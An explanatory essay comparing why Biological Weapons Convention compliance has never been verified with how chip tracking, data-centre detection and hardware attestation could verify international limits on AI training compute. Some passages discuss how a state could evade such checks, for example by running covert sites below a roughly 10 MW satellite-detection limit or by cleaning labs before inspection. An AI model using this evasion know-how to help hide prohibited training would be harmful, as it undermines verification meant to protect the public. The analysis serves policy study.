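# Why biological weapons are harder to verify than AI compute

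## What verification has to do, and what each kind of agreement would check

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, meaning germs and toxins intended for hostile use. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, and it has 189 member states according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). The treaty has no inspectorate, so no organisation routinely visits laboratories or factories to check compliance, and after half a century the members still have not agreed on a way to do it.

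Many proposals for international agreements on AI, by contrast, start with verification. Inspectors or monitoring devices would watch computing power: the specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the largest computations that run there. Biology and AI are both dual-use, meaning usable for peaceful and military purposes, so the record of the BWC seems a bad sign for such agreements. How bad a sign it is depends on what a verifier would have to look for in each case and what a state would reveal by letting the verifier look.

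Verification means using inspections, monitoring, declarations or intelligence to check whether the parties to an agreement keep its rules. A verifier has to confirm that declared activity is what its owner claims, for example that a plant declared as a vaccine factory makes only vaccine. A verifier also has to find undeclared activity, such as a plant that nobody reported. Visits, records and samples help with the first task but do little for the second, because somebody has to suspect an undeclared plant before anybody can visit it. To find such plants, states depend mostly on satellites, spies, defectors and trade data.

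Investigating an alleged biological attack is a different exercise from checking for secret development or production, as Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) point out in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*. The UN Secretary-General has a mechanism for investigating alleged attacks, separate from the BWC. The long argument over BWC verification is mainly about laboratories, factories and stores, which have no standing verification system.

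### Why states turn inspectors away

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, cannot be the only reason arms control is rare, because a state can prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access to its territory. States refuse that access because inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying. A team that confirms that a base has no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. A workable deal therefore has to provide enough transparency to make cheating risky without leaving the inspected state dangerously exposed.

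Coe and Vaynman put this into a model with two states, one that may arm in secret and one that watches. Take first a deal without inspections, where the watching state has only its own intelligence. Such a deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds within a given period with probability λ. Success is worth W to the cheater, compared with the V it would get if the deal simply collapsed. The left-hand side is what the cheater stands to lose. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, so it is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for restraint. The cheater forfeits the reward if the attempt succeeds, since the watching state will see the new weapons, or if it fails and the watching state notices, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts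 the future.

Suppose, with made-up numbers and leaving out the discount, that λ is 0.1, W − V is 20, k is 0.5 and S is 5. The temptation is then 1.5, and the deal holds only if the watching state catches at least 22% of failed attempts. If its spies and satellites catch fewer, the two sides need inspections, which raise τ. But inspections also improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict and worsen those of the inspected state. Past some point, the watching state does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. If inspections reach that point before τ is high enough, no level of openness can make the deal hold.

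The historical evidence comes from three arms competitions that account for almost 40% of all arming over the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed UN inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, and other governments naturally read this as a sign of guilt. On Coe and Vaynman's reading, Iraq had nothing to hide but expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have needed because it feared exposing its military weaknesses, while France would not accept a limit without them. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could count from outside.

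Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. This simplification is easier to accept for battleships than for fermentation tanks, where innocent work can look like weapons work.

### Two properties of a technology, four zones

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe describe technologies along two dimensions, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how far military and civilian development follow the same path, where and how states deploy the technology, and how fast a civilian asset can become a military one. The verifier needs to see more when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely the armed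 forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspection of a highly integrated technology would reveal more information unrelated to compliance, and so be more damaging to the inspected state.

Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 military technologies on both dimensions, splitting some of them by period, and compared the results with the arms control that states attempted. The combinations give four zones:

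| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | High | Low | Long-range rockets since 1970 | Limits with a mix of verification measures |
| Detection constraint | Low | Low | Nuclear technology since 1945 | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Disclosure constraint | High | High | Naval vessels since 1869 | Limits checked by national intelligence |
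| Dead zone | Low | High | Biology since 1953 (high on the civilian side only) | A ban with no verification system |

Missiles are the most instructive case because they moved from one zone to another. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked for extensive inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed limits in the SALT treaties. Reconnaissance satellites had also improved, and other scholars think this mattered more. Vaynman and Volpe respond by citing a declassified American intelligence estimate from 1971, which attributed the clearer picture to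 differences between the rockets themselves.

Civil and military uses of nuclear technology have always been hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States still accepted inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vaynman and Volpe argue that they did so because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's armed forces and industry. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but in the records of their talks with Washington they raised no fears about anything beyond the civil nuclear programme.

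Biology was once in a similar position. Vaynman and Volpe code pre-1953 biology, before molecular biology took off, as hard to distinguish but little used. Biotechnology has since spread through the civilian economy, and they place it in the dead zone, where the verifier needs intrusive access and the inspected party has most to lose by granting it. They expect the same two problems to defeat agreements on AI. They rate the support from the biological case as only moderate, because states did conclude a treaty. They also give chemical technology exactly the same codes as biology since 1953, with low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet they put it in the detection zone, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has a full inspection system. The two dimensions alone therefore cannot explain why only chemistry got inspectors. The organisms and equipment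 must explain part of the difference, and politics another part.

### What the BWC bans

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (treaty text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation). This rule, which lawyers and diplomats call the general purpose criterion, depends on purpose and quantity rather than on a list of forbidden germs. A related clause bans weapons and equipment for delivering such agents.

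Botulinum toxin, which militaries have tried to make into a weapon and doctors use as a medicine, shows how the rule works. A hospital's supply is legal, but a stock far larger than any medical or protective need could explain is illegal, even if nobody has loaded it into a bomb. This rule keeps the ban from going out of date, because it already covers organisms that nobody has yet engineered, but it also makes compliance harder to verify. The treaty sets no quantity at which a legal stock becomes illegal, and Tucker observes in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* that a judgment about compliance may come down to a subjective assessment of intent.

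Members can raise a suspicion by consulting one another under Article V or by complaining under Article VI to the UN Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. They also exchange yearly reports on relevant laboratories and activities. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, 113 members submitted a report in 2025, and 74 of them did not make theirs public.

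### Attempts to add verification

The first serious attempt to work out how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention began in 1991, after the Gulf War had drawn attention to Iraq's biological weapons programme. The treaty's members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. In September 1993 it reported on 21 measures and judged that combining some of them would strengthen the treaty.

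A special conference in 1994 then created a separate body, the Ad Hoc Group, to negotiate a legally binding protocol. It met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. Revill and colleagues, two of whom took part, recall that the last version of its working text still had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. In 2001 the chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, proposed a 210-page compromise. According to Tucker, its monitoring rules addressed both of the verifier's jobs. States would declare their dual-use facilities and accept routine visits to them, and any member could request a short-notice investigation of a suspicious site, declared or not. The United States rejected the text in July 2001, calling it ineffective and a risk to biodefence and trade secrets, and the negotiations collapsed. Some papers on AI agreements wrongly credit this draft to VEREX, which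 had finished its work eight years earlier.

Verification returned to the formal agenda only in 2022, when the BWC's Ninth Review Conference set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, and Richard Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have raised objections in recent sessions. Outside the group, President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The US government has published few details. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes proposals to use AI for detecting weapons programmes or supporting BWC verification as largely untested.

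CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the working group's draft report. That figure overstates progress on verification, because the verification passages that delegates had nearly settled concern what future discussions might cover. Even full agreement on the report would leave the treaty without inspectors for now. Agreement on individual paragraphs also lapses if the report as a whole fails. The group's tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for consensus that week. The report would go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, whose dates the members are due to set at their annual meeting on 14–16 December.

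### What an AI agreement would count

An agreement on AI compute would instead cover the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The chips adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable chips.

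Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which an agreement's rules apply. A simple rule might require each party to declare the location and dates of every training run larger than 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run effectively uses 40% of that capacity, a data centre with 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days, while one with 1,000 chips would take almost eight years.

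Under this rule the verifier would still have the same two jobs. At a declared data centre, inspectors would confirm that the chips carried out the declared run and not a larger one as well. Everywhere else, they or their governments' intelligence services would look for undeclared clusters of chips big enough to cross the threshold. But to judge compliance, an inspector under the threshold rule would need only a location and a count of operations, whereas an inspector under the BWC would have to determine what a culture of bacteria is for. The count is still only a proxy, because governments care about what a model can do and FLOP measures the computation used to make it.

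## Why inspectors struggle to find a biological weapons programme

Inspectors usually look at the equipment around a bacterial culture to work out what the culture is for, but in biology the equipment is rarely conclusive. They also have to find the right building, get there before the staff have cleaned it, and rule out the possibility that the work is defensive. Governments have faced each of these difficulties in practice.

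### The same equipment serves both purposes

Vaccine makers, breweries and animal feed producers all use fermenters, which are tanks for growing microbes under controlled conditions. A weapons programme needs much the same tanks, so finding one shows only that a plant might be able to make a weapon. Inspectors therefore look for supplies, equipment or building features that the plant's declared purpose does not explain.

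UN inspectors spent four years looking for evidence of a weapons programme at Al Hakam, a site that Iraq had declared as an animal feed factory. They worked for the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council had set up after the 1991 Gulf War with far stronger powers than treaty inspectors normally have. According to the *Fifteenth quarterly report on the activities of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification* (2003), by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, inspectors saw on their early visits that some of the declared sites could have served a weapons programme but found no conclusive evidence that they had. A former UNSCOM official cited in CBW Events said that one team reported internally in 1994 that Al Hakam could not be used to make biological weapons.

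The inspectors made more progress with purchase records. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), UNSCOM tried in autumn 1994 to account for all the equipment and growth media (the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria) that Iraq had acquired. In April 1995, the United Nations (1995) reported that an Iraqi purchasing agency had imported nearly 39,000 kg of media in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories. By Iraq's own declarations, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the order would have lasted them almost two centuries, although the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five years.

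The media had also come in drums of 25 to 100 kg, whereas hospitals normally buy packages of a kilogram or less because opened media spoil quickly. Inspectors located about 22 tonnes. Iraq said that it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, and that rioters there had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. It produced documents to support part of this account but later admitted that it had "recreated" them. Al Hakam had costly safety features that a feed factory does not need, and Iraq had falsified the destination on a certificate for one of its fermenters.

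On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programmes for much of their history, fled to Jordan. Iraq then disclosed that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with these agents, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995).

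The mismatch in growth media exposed Iraq's cover story as false, but the weapons were revealed only after a defection. The accounting worked partly because Iraq had bought abroad, so foreign suppliers held records that Iraq could not alter. By October 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites in Iraq, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, and its biological monitoring team had made more than 150 visits in six months. A government would probably not accept inspections on this scale unless it had just lost a war.

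### A weapons plant can be small

Iraq's purchases stood out because they were large. A smaller programme would leave less evidence, and Tucker notes that even relatively small amounts of a biological agent can be militarily significant.

In 1999 and 2000, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency tested whether a small biological weapons plant would give off signs that an outsider could detect. In Project BACUS (Biotechnology Activity Characterization by Unconventional Signatures), a team used commercially available parts to fit out a plant in disused buildings at the Nevada Test Site. The project cost about $1.6 million, and the plant produced roughly a kilogram of harmless bacteria as a stand-in for a weapons agent. The New York Times revealed the project in September 2001, but the Pentagon has published little about what its instruments picked up. The public evidence therefore shows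 that a team could build the plant cheaply, but not how hard it would have been for an intelligence service to find.

A small plant is not enough to give a state a working weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese terrorist group with plenty of money and expertise, failed in nine attempts at a biological attack (Rosenberg, *Allergic Reaction*). A state that wants a reliable weapon has to test it, build munitions and train people, and these activities are harder to hide than a room with a fermenter. Verifiers do better to look for the whole programme than for the plant alone. In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Zakaria and Naik (2025) propose combining many indicators, such as unusual purchases and disease outbreaks. They warn against watching only the highest-security laboratories, since a network of small ones could also produce a weapon.

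Setting a maximum legal quantity would not solve the problem. During the protocol negotiations, Russia proposed a threshold quantity for each agent, below which a facility would count as compliant. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, objects that this would have created safe harbours for weapons work. The objection is strong because bacteria multiply, and a laboratory under the limit today could be far over it within days.

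### Why chemical weapons got inspectors

Unlike biological agents, chemical agents do not multiply, and Tucker points out that a chemical arsenal takes many tonnes of agent. This is probably the largest physical difference between chemical and biological weapons, yet Vaynman and Volpe score the two identically. Their scores for distinguishability and integration do not account for how much material a weapons programme needs.

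Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, contrasted biological weapons with chemical ones when he rejected the draft protocol in Geneva on 25 July 2001. In his speech, printed in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that, for economic reasons, only a limited number of chemical plants produce the key ingredients of chemical weapons. The ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so the plants need recognisable equipment. States can list these plants, inspectors can visit them regularly, and an unlisted plant is suspicious for that reason alone. Mahley said that almost any biological facility of some size could be diverted to weapons work.

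Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, reply that he overstated how complete the chemical system is. Plants do not have to be declared if they could make the listed chemicals but do not, or if they make only small amounts. The chemical inspectorate's plans for 2000, which they reproduce, support this. It expected to carry out six inspections among some 5,500 general organic chemical plants, though it also planned 25 for the 35 sites that handled the chemicals of greatest concern. Inspectors could focus on those sites because the treaty can name the chemicals, and some of them, such as sarin, have no legitimate use, whereas dangerous microbes are also used for legitimate purposes such as developing vaccines.

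When diplomats negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, several states had admitted to owning chemical weapons and factories, so inspectors would have something to count and watch being destroyed. No state was admitting to a biological stockpile that it meant to keep when the Biological Weapons Convention was being negotiated. Revill and colleagues quote Nikita Smidovich, a former UN inspector, who thinks that chemical companies accepted inspections partly out of "historical guilt" about their role in chemical warfare. Biotechnology companies felt no such guilt and never accepted routine inspections.

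Chemical weapons programmes are easier to find than biological ones, but they can still be hidden. Iraq hid the true scale of its work on the nerve agent VX from UNSCOM until 1995, after four years of inspections.

### The evidence can disappear

A state can destroy its living agents and grow more later, so it does not have to keep a stockpile that inspectors could find. Modern plants have built-in cleaning systems that, according to Tucker, could remove all traces of an agent within hours. Iraq told inspectors that it had cleaned its sites from June to August 1991, finishing before the first biological team arrived.

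The Soviet Union ran a large part of its secret biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Western governments understood little of this until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The British and American governments put pressure on Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 a joint team from the two countries visited four Biopreparat sites.

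The Soviet hosts had months to prepare. They cleaned laboratories, removed equipment, limited where the visitors could go, and explained whatever remained as defensive research. The team still saw production capacity that made little sense for civilian work, and a test chamber with what looked like blast marks on its walls. At the Vector institute in Siberia, an employee mentioned work on smallpox, a virus the Soviet Union was supposed to keep only in Moscow. The team left convinced that the programme was offensive, but had not found a weapon. Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat deputy director who had helped organise the concealment, defected to the United States in 1992 and gave an insider's account of it.

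In both Iraq and the Soviet Union, inspectors could raise strong suspicions, which evidence from insiders came close to confirming. Russian negotiators seem to have understood the importance of such evidence. Ward reports that they later proposed to bar evidence from defectors when BWC members decided whether to investigate a suspected violation.

Inspectors can now also use genetic analysis to study the traces that a clean-up leaves behind. In 1996 UNSCOM took samples from a dump at Al Hakam, and in 2003 UNMOVIC dug up two bombs at a firing range. Laboratories found the same strain of anthrax in both places, matching the one Iraq said it had used. The traces had survived for more than a decade. But by then Iraq had confessed and told inspectors where it had dumped the material, so the analysis only confirmed its account.

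Sequencing has since become faster and portable, and Zakaria and Naik list it among the tools a BWC verification system could use. It can partly make up for evidence lost in a clean-up, most clearly when a site has denied ever handling an organism and inspectors find its DNA there. It cannot show why the organism was there, and a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to hold the same strain. Tracing a sample to its source is also difficult. A panel of the US National Research Council concluded in 2011 that science alone could not establish where the anthrax in the 2001 letter attacks came from, even though the FBI had collected more than a thousand samples for comparison. Inspectors also need permission to take samples. The 2001 draft protocol prohibited sampling on ordinary visits, a restriction that Rosenberg attributes to the United States.

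### Defensive work can look offensive

The BWC allows defensive research, and a government that wants to test a vaccine or a detector may need the agent it is defending against. An inspector can find the agent and still not know what the government intends to do with it.

The same New York Times report that revealed Project BACUS described two other American projects. The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and tested it with harmless material to see how well the design worked. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine still protected against it. US officials regarded all three projects as defensive and legal, but the government had left them out of its yearly BWC reports. If UNSCOM had found a small undeclared germ plant, a germ bomb and plans for a modified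 strain of anthrax in Iraq, it would almost certainly have rejected the explanation that they were for defence.

Russia used the same ambiguity after invading Ukraine in 2022, when it alleged that Ukrainian laboratories that had received Pentagon support were part of a weapons programme. Ukraine and the United States said the laboratories worked on public and animal health, and UN officials said they knew of no weapons programme. A formal meeting of BWC members in September ended without agreement. Russia then became the first state to take a complaint to the Security Council under the treaty, asking for an investigation. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

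More openness about biodefence would help ease sincere suspicions. Spain and Australia both reported on practice visits to biodefence facilities in 2000, and Pearson and colleagues cite these among the evidence that visits pose little risk to secrets. But a state cannot reveal everything about its defences without showing an attacker where they are weak. Openness would also do little to satisfy an accuser who does not want to be convinced. Russia complained about American support for Ukraine's laboratories even though that support had been public knowledge well before then.

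### The dispute over the 2001 protocol

Mahley cited all of these problems in arguing against the draft protocol. He said the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities that could be relevant to the treaty, and that the list kept changing. The protocol would cover an almost random selection of such facilities, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. A country that did cheat could use a site it didn't have to declare. He added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

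He also thought that visits would harm innocent facilities by exposing commercial secrets. A plant's capacity reveals the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment may make it more efficient than its rivals. He thought that exempting biodefence work would give cheats somewhere to hide, while requiring full declarations would expose sensitive work.

Supporters of the protocol could point to VEREX's finding that measures would help when combined. For example, a declaration gives a visiting team something to check, and import data may show what the declaration left out. But VEREX acknowledged that some of the measures had technical shortcomings, and Ward, who thinks the protocol was a bad idea from the start, calls VEREX's results "vague and inconclusive". The results support the view that verification measures would help, but they give little idea of how much.

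Rosenberg reports how Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, answered the problem of undeclared sites. A cheat would ideally work inside a commercial plant, because the business would explain the staff, equipment and purchases. If the state had to declare the plant and accept visits, the cheat would probably not risk using it. The work would have to move to a secret site, where any sign of activity would be suspicious because there would be no business to explain it. On this view, the system is partly meant to push cheats into undeclared sites.

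How much this would hinder a cheat depends on how hard it is to run a secret plant, and Project BACUS suggests that a small one need not cost much. Iraq also showed that a state can hide the purpose of a plant it has declared. It let inspectors into Al Hakam and kept up its cover story for four years, although by its own account it had already ended the weapons programme by then.

Pearson and colleagues answered Mahley's speech point by point. They wrote that the protocol would cover only the most relevant sites, which national surveys put at 30 to 50 in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries together. No country would receive more than seven randomly chosen visits a year, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration made about 22,000 inspections annually. This is a good answer to the complaint about the burden on industry but a weaker one to the complaint about cheats, because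 a short list leaves out most of the plants that could make biological weapons.

The objection about trade secrets looks like the weakest of the American arguments. By Rosenberg's count, other countries held 12 trial visits and concluded each time that hosts could protect confidential information. The United States reported no trial visits of its own. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that he was confident the problem could be solved. The trials are weaker evidence on whether inspectors could detect a weapons programme, because the hosts had nothing to hide.

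In August 2001, Pearson and colleagues could not see what worried the United States about biodefence, since other countries with biodefence programmes had accepted the text. A few weeks later, the New York Times reported officials as saying that a significant reason for the US rejection was the need to keep certain biodefence projects secret.

The two sides disagreed largely because they applied different standards. Rosenberg explains that American officials called a treaty verifiable only if they could detect a violation with high confidence before it became a military threat. Nobody claimed that the protocol would achieve this. Its supporters compared it with the existing treaty, which had no inspections, and by that standard it was an improvement. James Leonard, a former US ambassador, told Congress that July that completing the protocol would serve American security despite its imperfections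 (USINFO, 2001).

Ward doubts that the American decision changed the outcome, because Russia, Iran and others would have blocked any text that did not meet their own demands. According to Pearson and colleagues, more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had just endorsed the chairman's text as the basis for a decision, but the rules required consensus, so a few holdouts could have blocked it. In 2010 Mahley conceded that American agencies had worked out why other countries' proposals would fail without developing any that might succeed. Dando and Whitby, who quote him in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (2024), date the change in the American position to 2022, when the US delegation told the BWC's review conference that members should again explore "possible verification measures".

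## What makes AI compute easier to check

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that controls on AI face "insurmountable challenges". A hospital and an army can use the same model, and companies and armed forces are building AI into much of what they do, so AI falls into the same dead zone as biology. Their conclusion is convincing for a treaty that banned, say, military image recognition, because an inspector would have to examine the software in every drone and warehouse camera to learn what it was for.

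Most proposals for AI agreements avoid this problem by checking the chips and training runs behind the largest models rather than applications. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing power a better target than data, algorithms or finished models. It is detectable, because large training runs need a lot of equipment and electricity. It is excludable, because governments can keep advanced chips from a buyer. It is also quantifiable, because engineers can count operations. An anthrax culture, by contrast, is easy to hide and hard to keep from a determined state, and measuring how much a state has is of little use because the culture can grow.

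### A rule about quantity

A compute threshold does not require the verifier to judge purpose, as the BWC does. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, a training run that uses twice that much breaks the rule whether the developer wanted to design vaccines or missiles. The difficulty of telling military from civilian work therefore matters much less. However, the threshold also catches harmless projects, and it misses dangerous models that need less computation, which become more common as training methods improve.

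Thresholds for chips would also avoid the problem with Russia's proposed thresholds for germs, because chips do not multiply. A building with 1,000 chips will not have more unless somebody delivers them.

Governments have already written compute thresholds into law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it places extra duties on the developer. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above a threshold, until the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. These rules show that officials can administer a numerical limit, but they are poor evidence that anyone can verify one because, as Ansari points out, they relied on figures that the companies reported themselves.

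### Few companies can make the chips

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Biology has no such short list of suppliers, and a weapons plant can buy the same fermenter as a brewery.

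*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how an agreement could use this bottleneck. Monitors would register each new chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it reached a monitored data centre. The parties would normally refuse to transfer chips or chip-making machines to anyone outside the system. A factory whose output the monitors could not follow would have to stop production.

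If a packaging plant's records show that 50,000 chips left in a month and inspectors find 49,000 of them in registered data centres, somebody has to explain the missing 1,000, just as Iraq had to explain its missing 17 tonnes of growth media. Like Iraq, which bought its media from abroad, most states import their AI chips and so could not alter the suppliers' records.

A state could try to evade the tracking by making chips in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is infeasible for frontier AI chips today, because the factories are too large and complex to hide, and they expect that to remain true for some years. If they are right and the tracking works, verifiers would only have to search for chips that existed before the agreement began. Verifiers of a biological agreement could never limit their search in this way, because a state can regrow a destroyed stockpile from a single vial.

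Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. Epoch counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which is still enough to make evasion a concern.

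Tracing a chip to its owner does not reveal where it is. The data centres Epoch has identified house only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the world total. But Epoch looked only for large sites and used public material such as building permits, company documents and satellite images. Inspectors with access to company records should be able to locate a much larger share.

Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether such a system is technically feasible. They leave open whether companies and governments would accept it, and how the United States and China would each check that the other was tracking its chips honestly.

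### Large data centres are hard to hide

A chip in the class of Nvidia's H100, which researchers often use as a unit of comparison, draws about 1 kW, including its share of the server's power. A site with 10,000 of them therefore draws about 10 MW around the clock, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect at about this size.

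The cooling equipment makes the site recognisable. The chips would fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but removing 10 MW of heat takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. But a site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

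How this limit compares with a banned training run is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a state wants to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, on chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that effectively use 40% of that capacity. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so

chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

These chips would draw about 32 MW, three times the detection limit. To stay below the limit, the state could use just under 10,000 chips, but the run would then take more than nine months.

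How much easier AI compute is to check depends heavily on where an agreement sets its threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would prohibit training above a fixed amount of computation. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and the strictest at 10²⁴. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need some 320,000 chips and as much power as a small city, whereas a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 320 chips, which satellites would probably miss.

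Electricity records offer another way to find large sites. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. That was probably an undercount, and companies have built many more since. Inspectors would also have to rule out other sites with a constant heavy load, such as smelters and cryptocurrency mines (the US government has identified 137 of these mines). The list would still be manageable compared with the thousands of relevant biological facilities that Mahley counted in the United States alone.

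The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes from one open study, in which Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but none of the owners in the sample was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that was trying might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. The 32,000-chip site falls within that range, so satellites alone could not rule it out.

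### Recording what the chips do

After finding a data centre, verifiers still need records made during its training runs to tell whether the owner is keeping the rules. Those records must be hard for the owner to fake, because the chips can't be used to check them. In biology, inspectors can sometimes work backwards from physical traces, as UN laboratories did with the anthrax from Al Hakam, but a chip that has just finished a prohibited training run looks the same as one that has spent the year answering customers' questions.

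*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six ways to get this evidence, which it calls layers. One uses features inside the chips, two use external devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people. The layers are largely independent, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others. All six apply to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

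The features inside the chip would provide attestation, in which the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software it is about to run and signs that fingerprint with a secret key built into the hardware. A verifier who knows the fingerprint of the declared software can check that it matches the signed one. In a fuller version, the chip would also log its activity for confidential analysis, so the verifier could confirm a claim about a training run without seeing the model or the data.

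Many chips already have basic versions of these features to protect customers against hackers. Those customers want the protection to work, but a cheating state would own the chips and have years to attack them. The buyer may also suspect that the manufacturer has built in a back door. Baker and colleagues list what is still missing, including a way to prove what a chip is computing even when its owner tries to disguise it. Older chips with weak security might have to be replaced.

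Counting operations on the chip is at a similar stage. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that a version fit for a treaty would take 18 months to four years to develop. Spreading it widely enough would take about four more years. Ansari argues that such hardware should aim to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, as in nuclear inspections. Inspectors do not need an unbreakable seal if a broken one counts as evidence of cheating.

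A network tap is a separate device that copies the data passing between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips must keep exchanging results. Experts from both sides would examine the tap before installation, and a computer that both sides trusted would then check whether the traffic matched the declared work. Operators could add taps to existing data centres, but the strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chips. Suitable taps, analysis software and trusted computers all still need to be developed.

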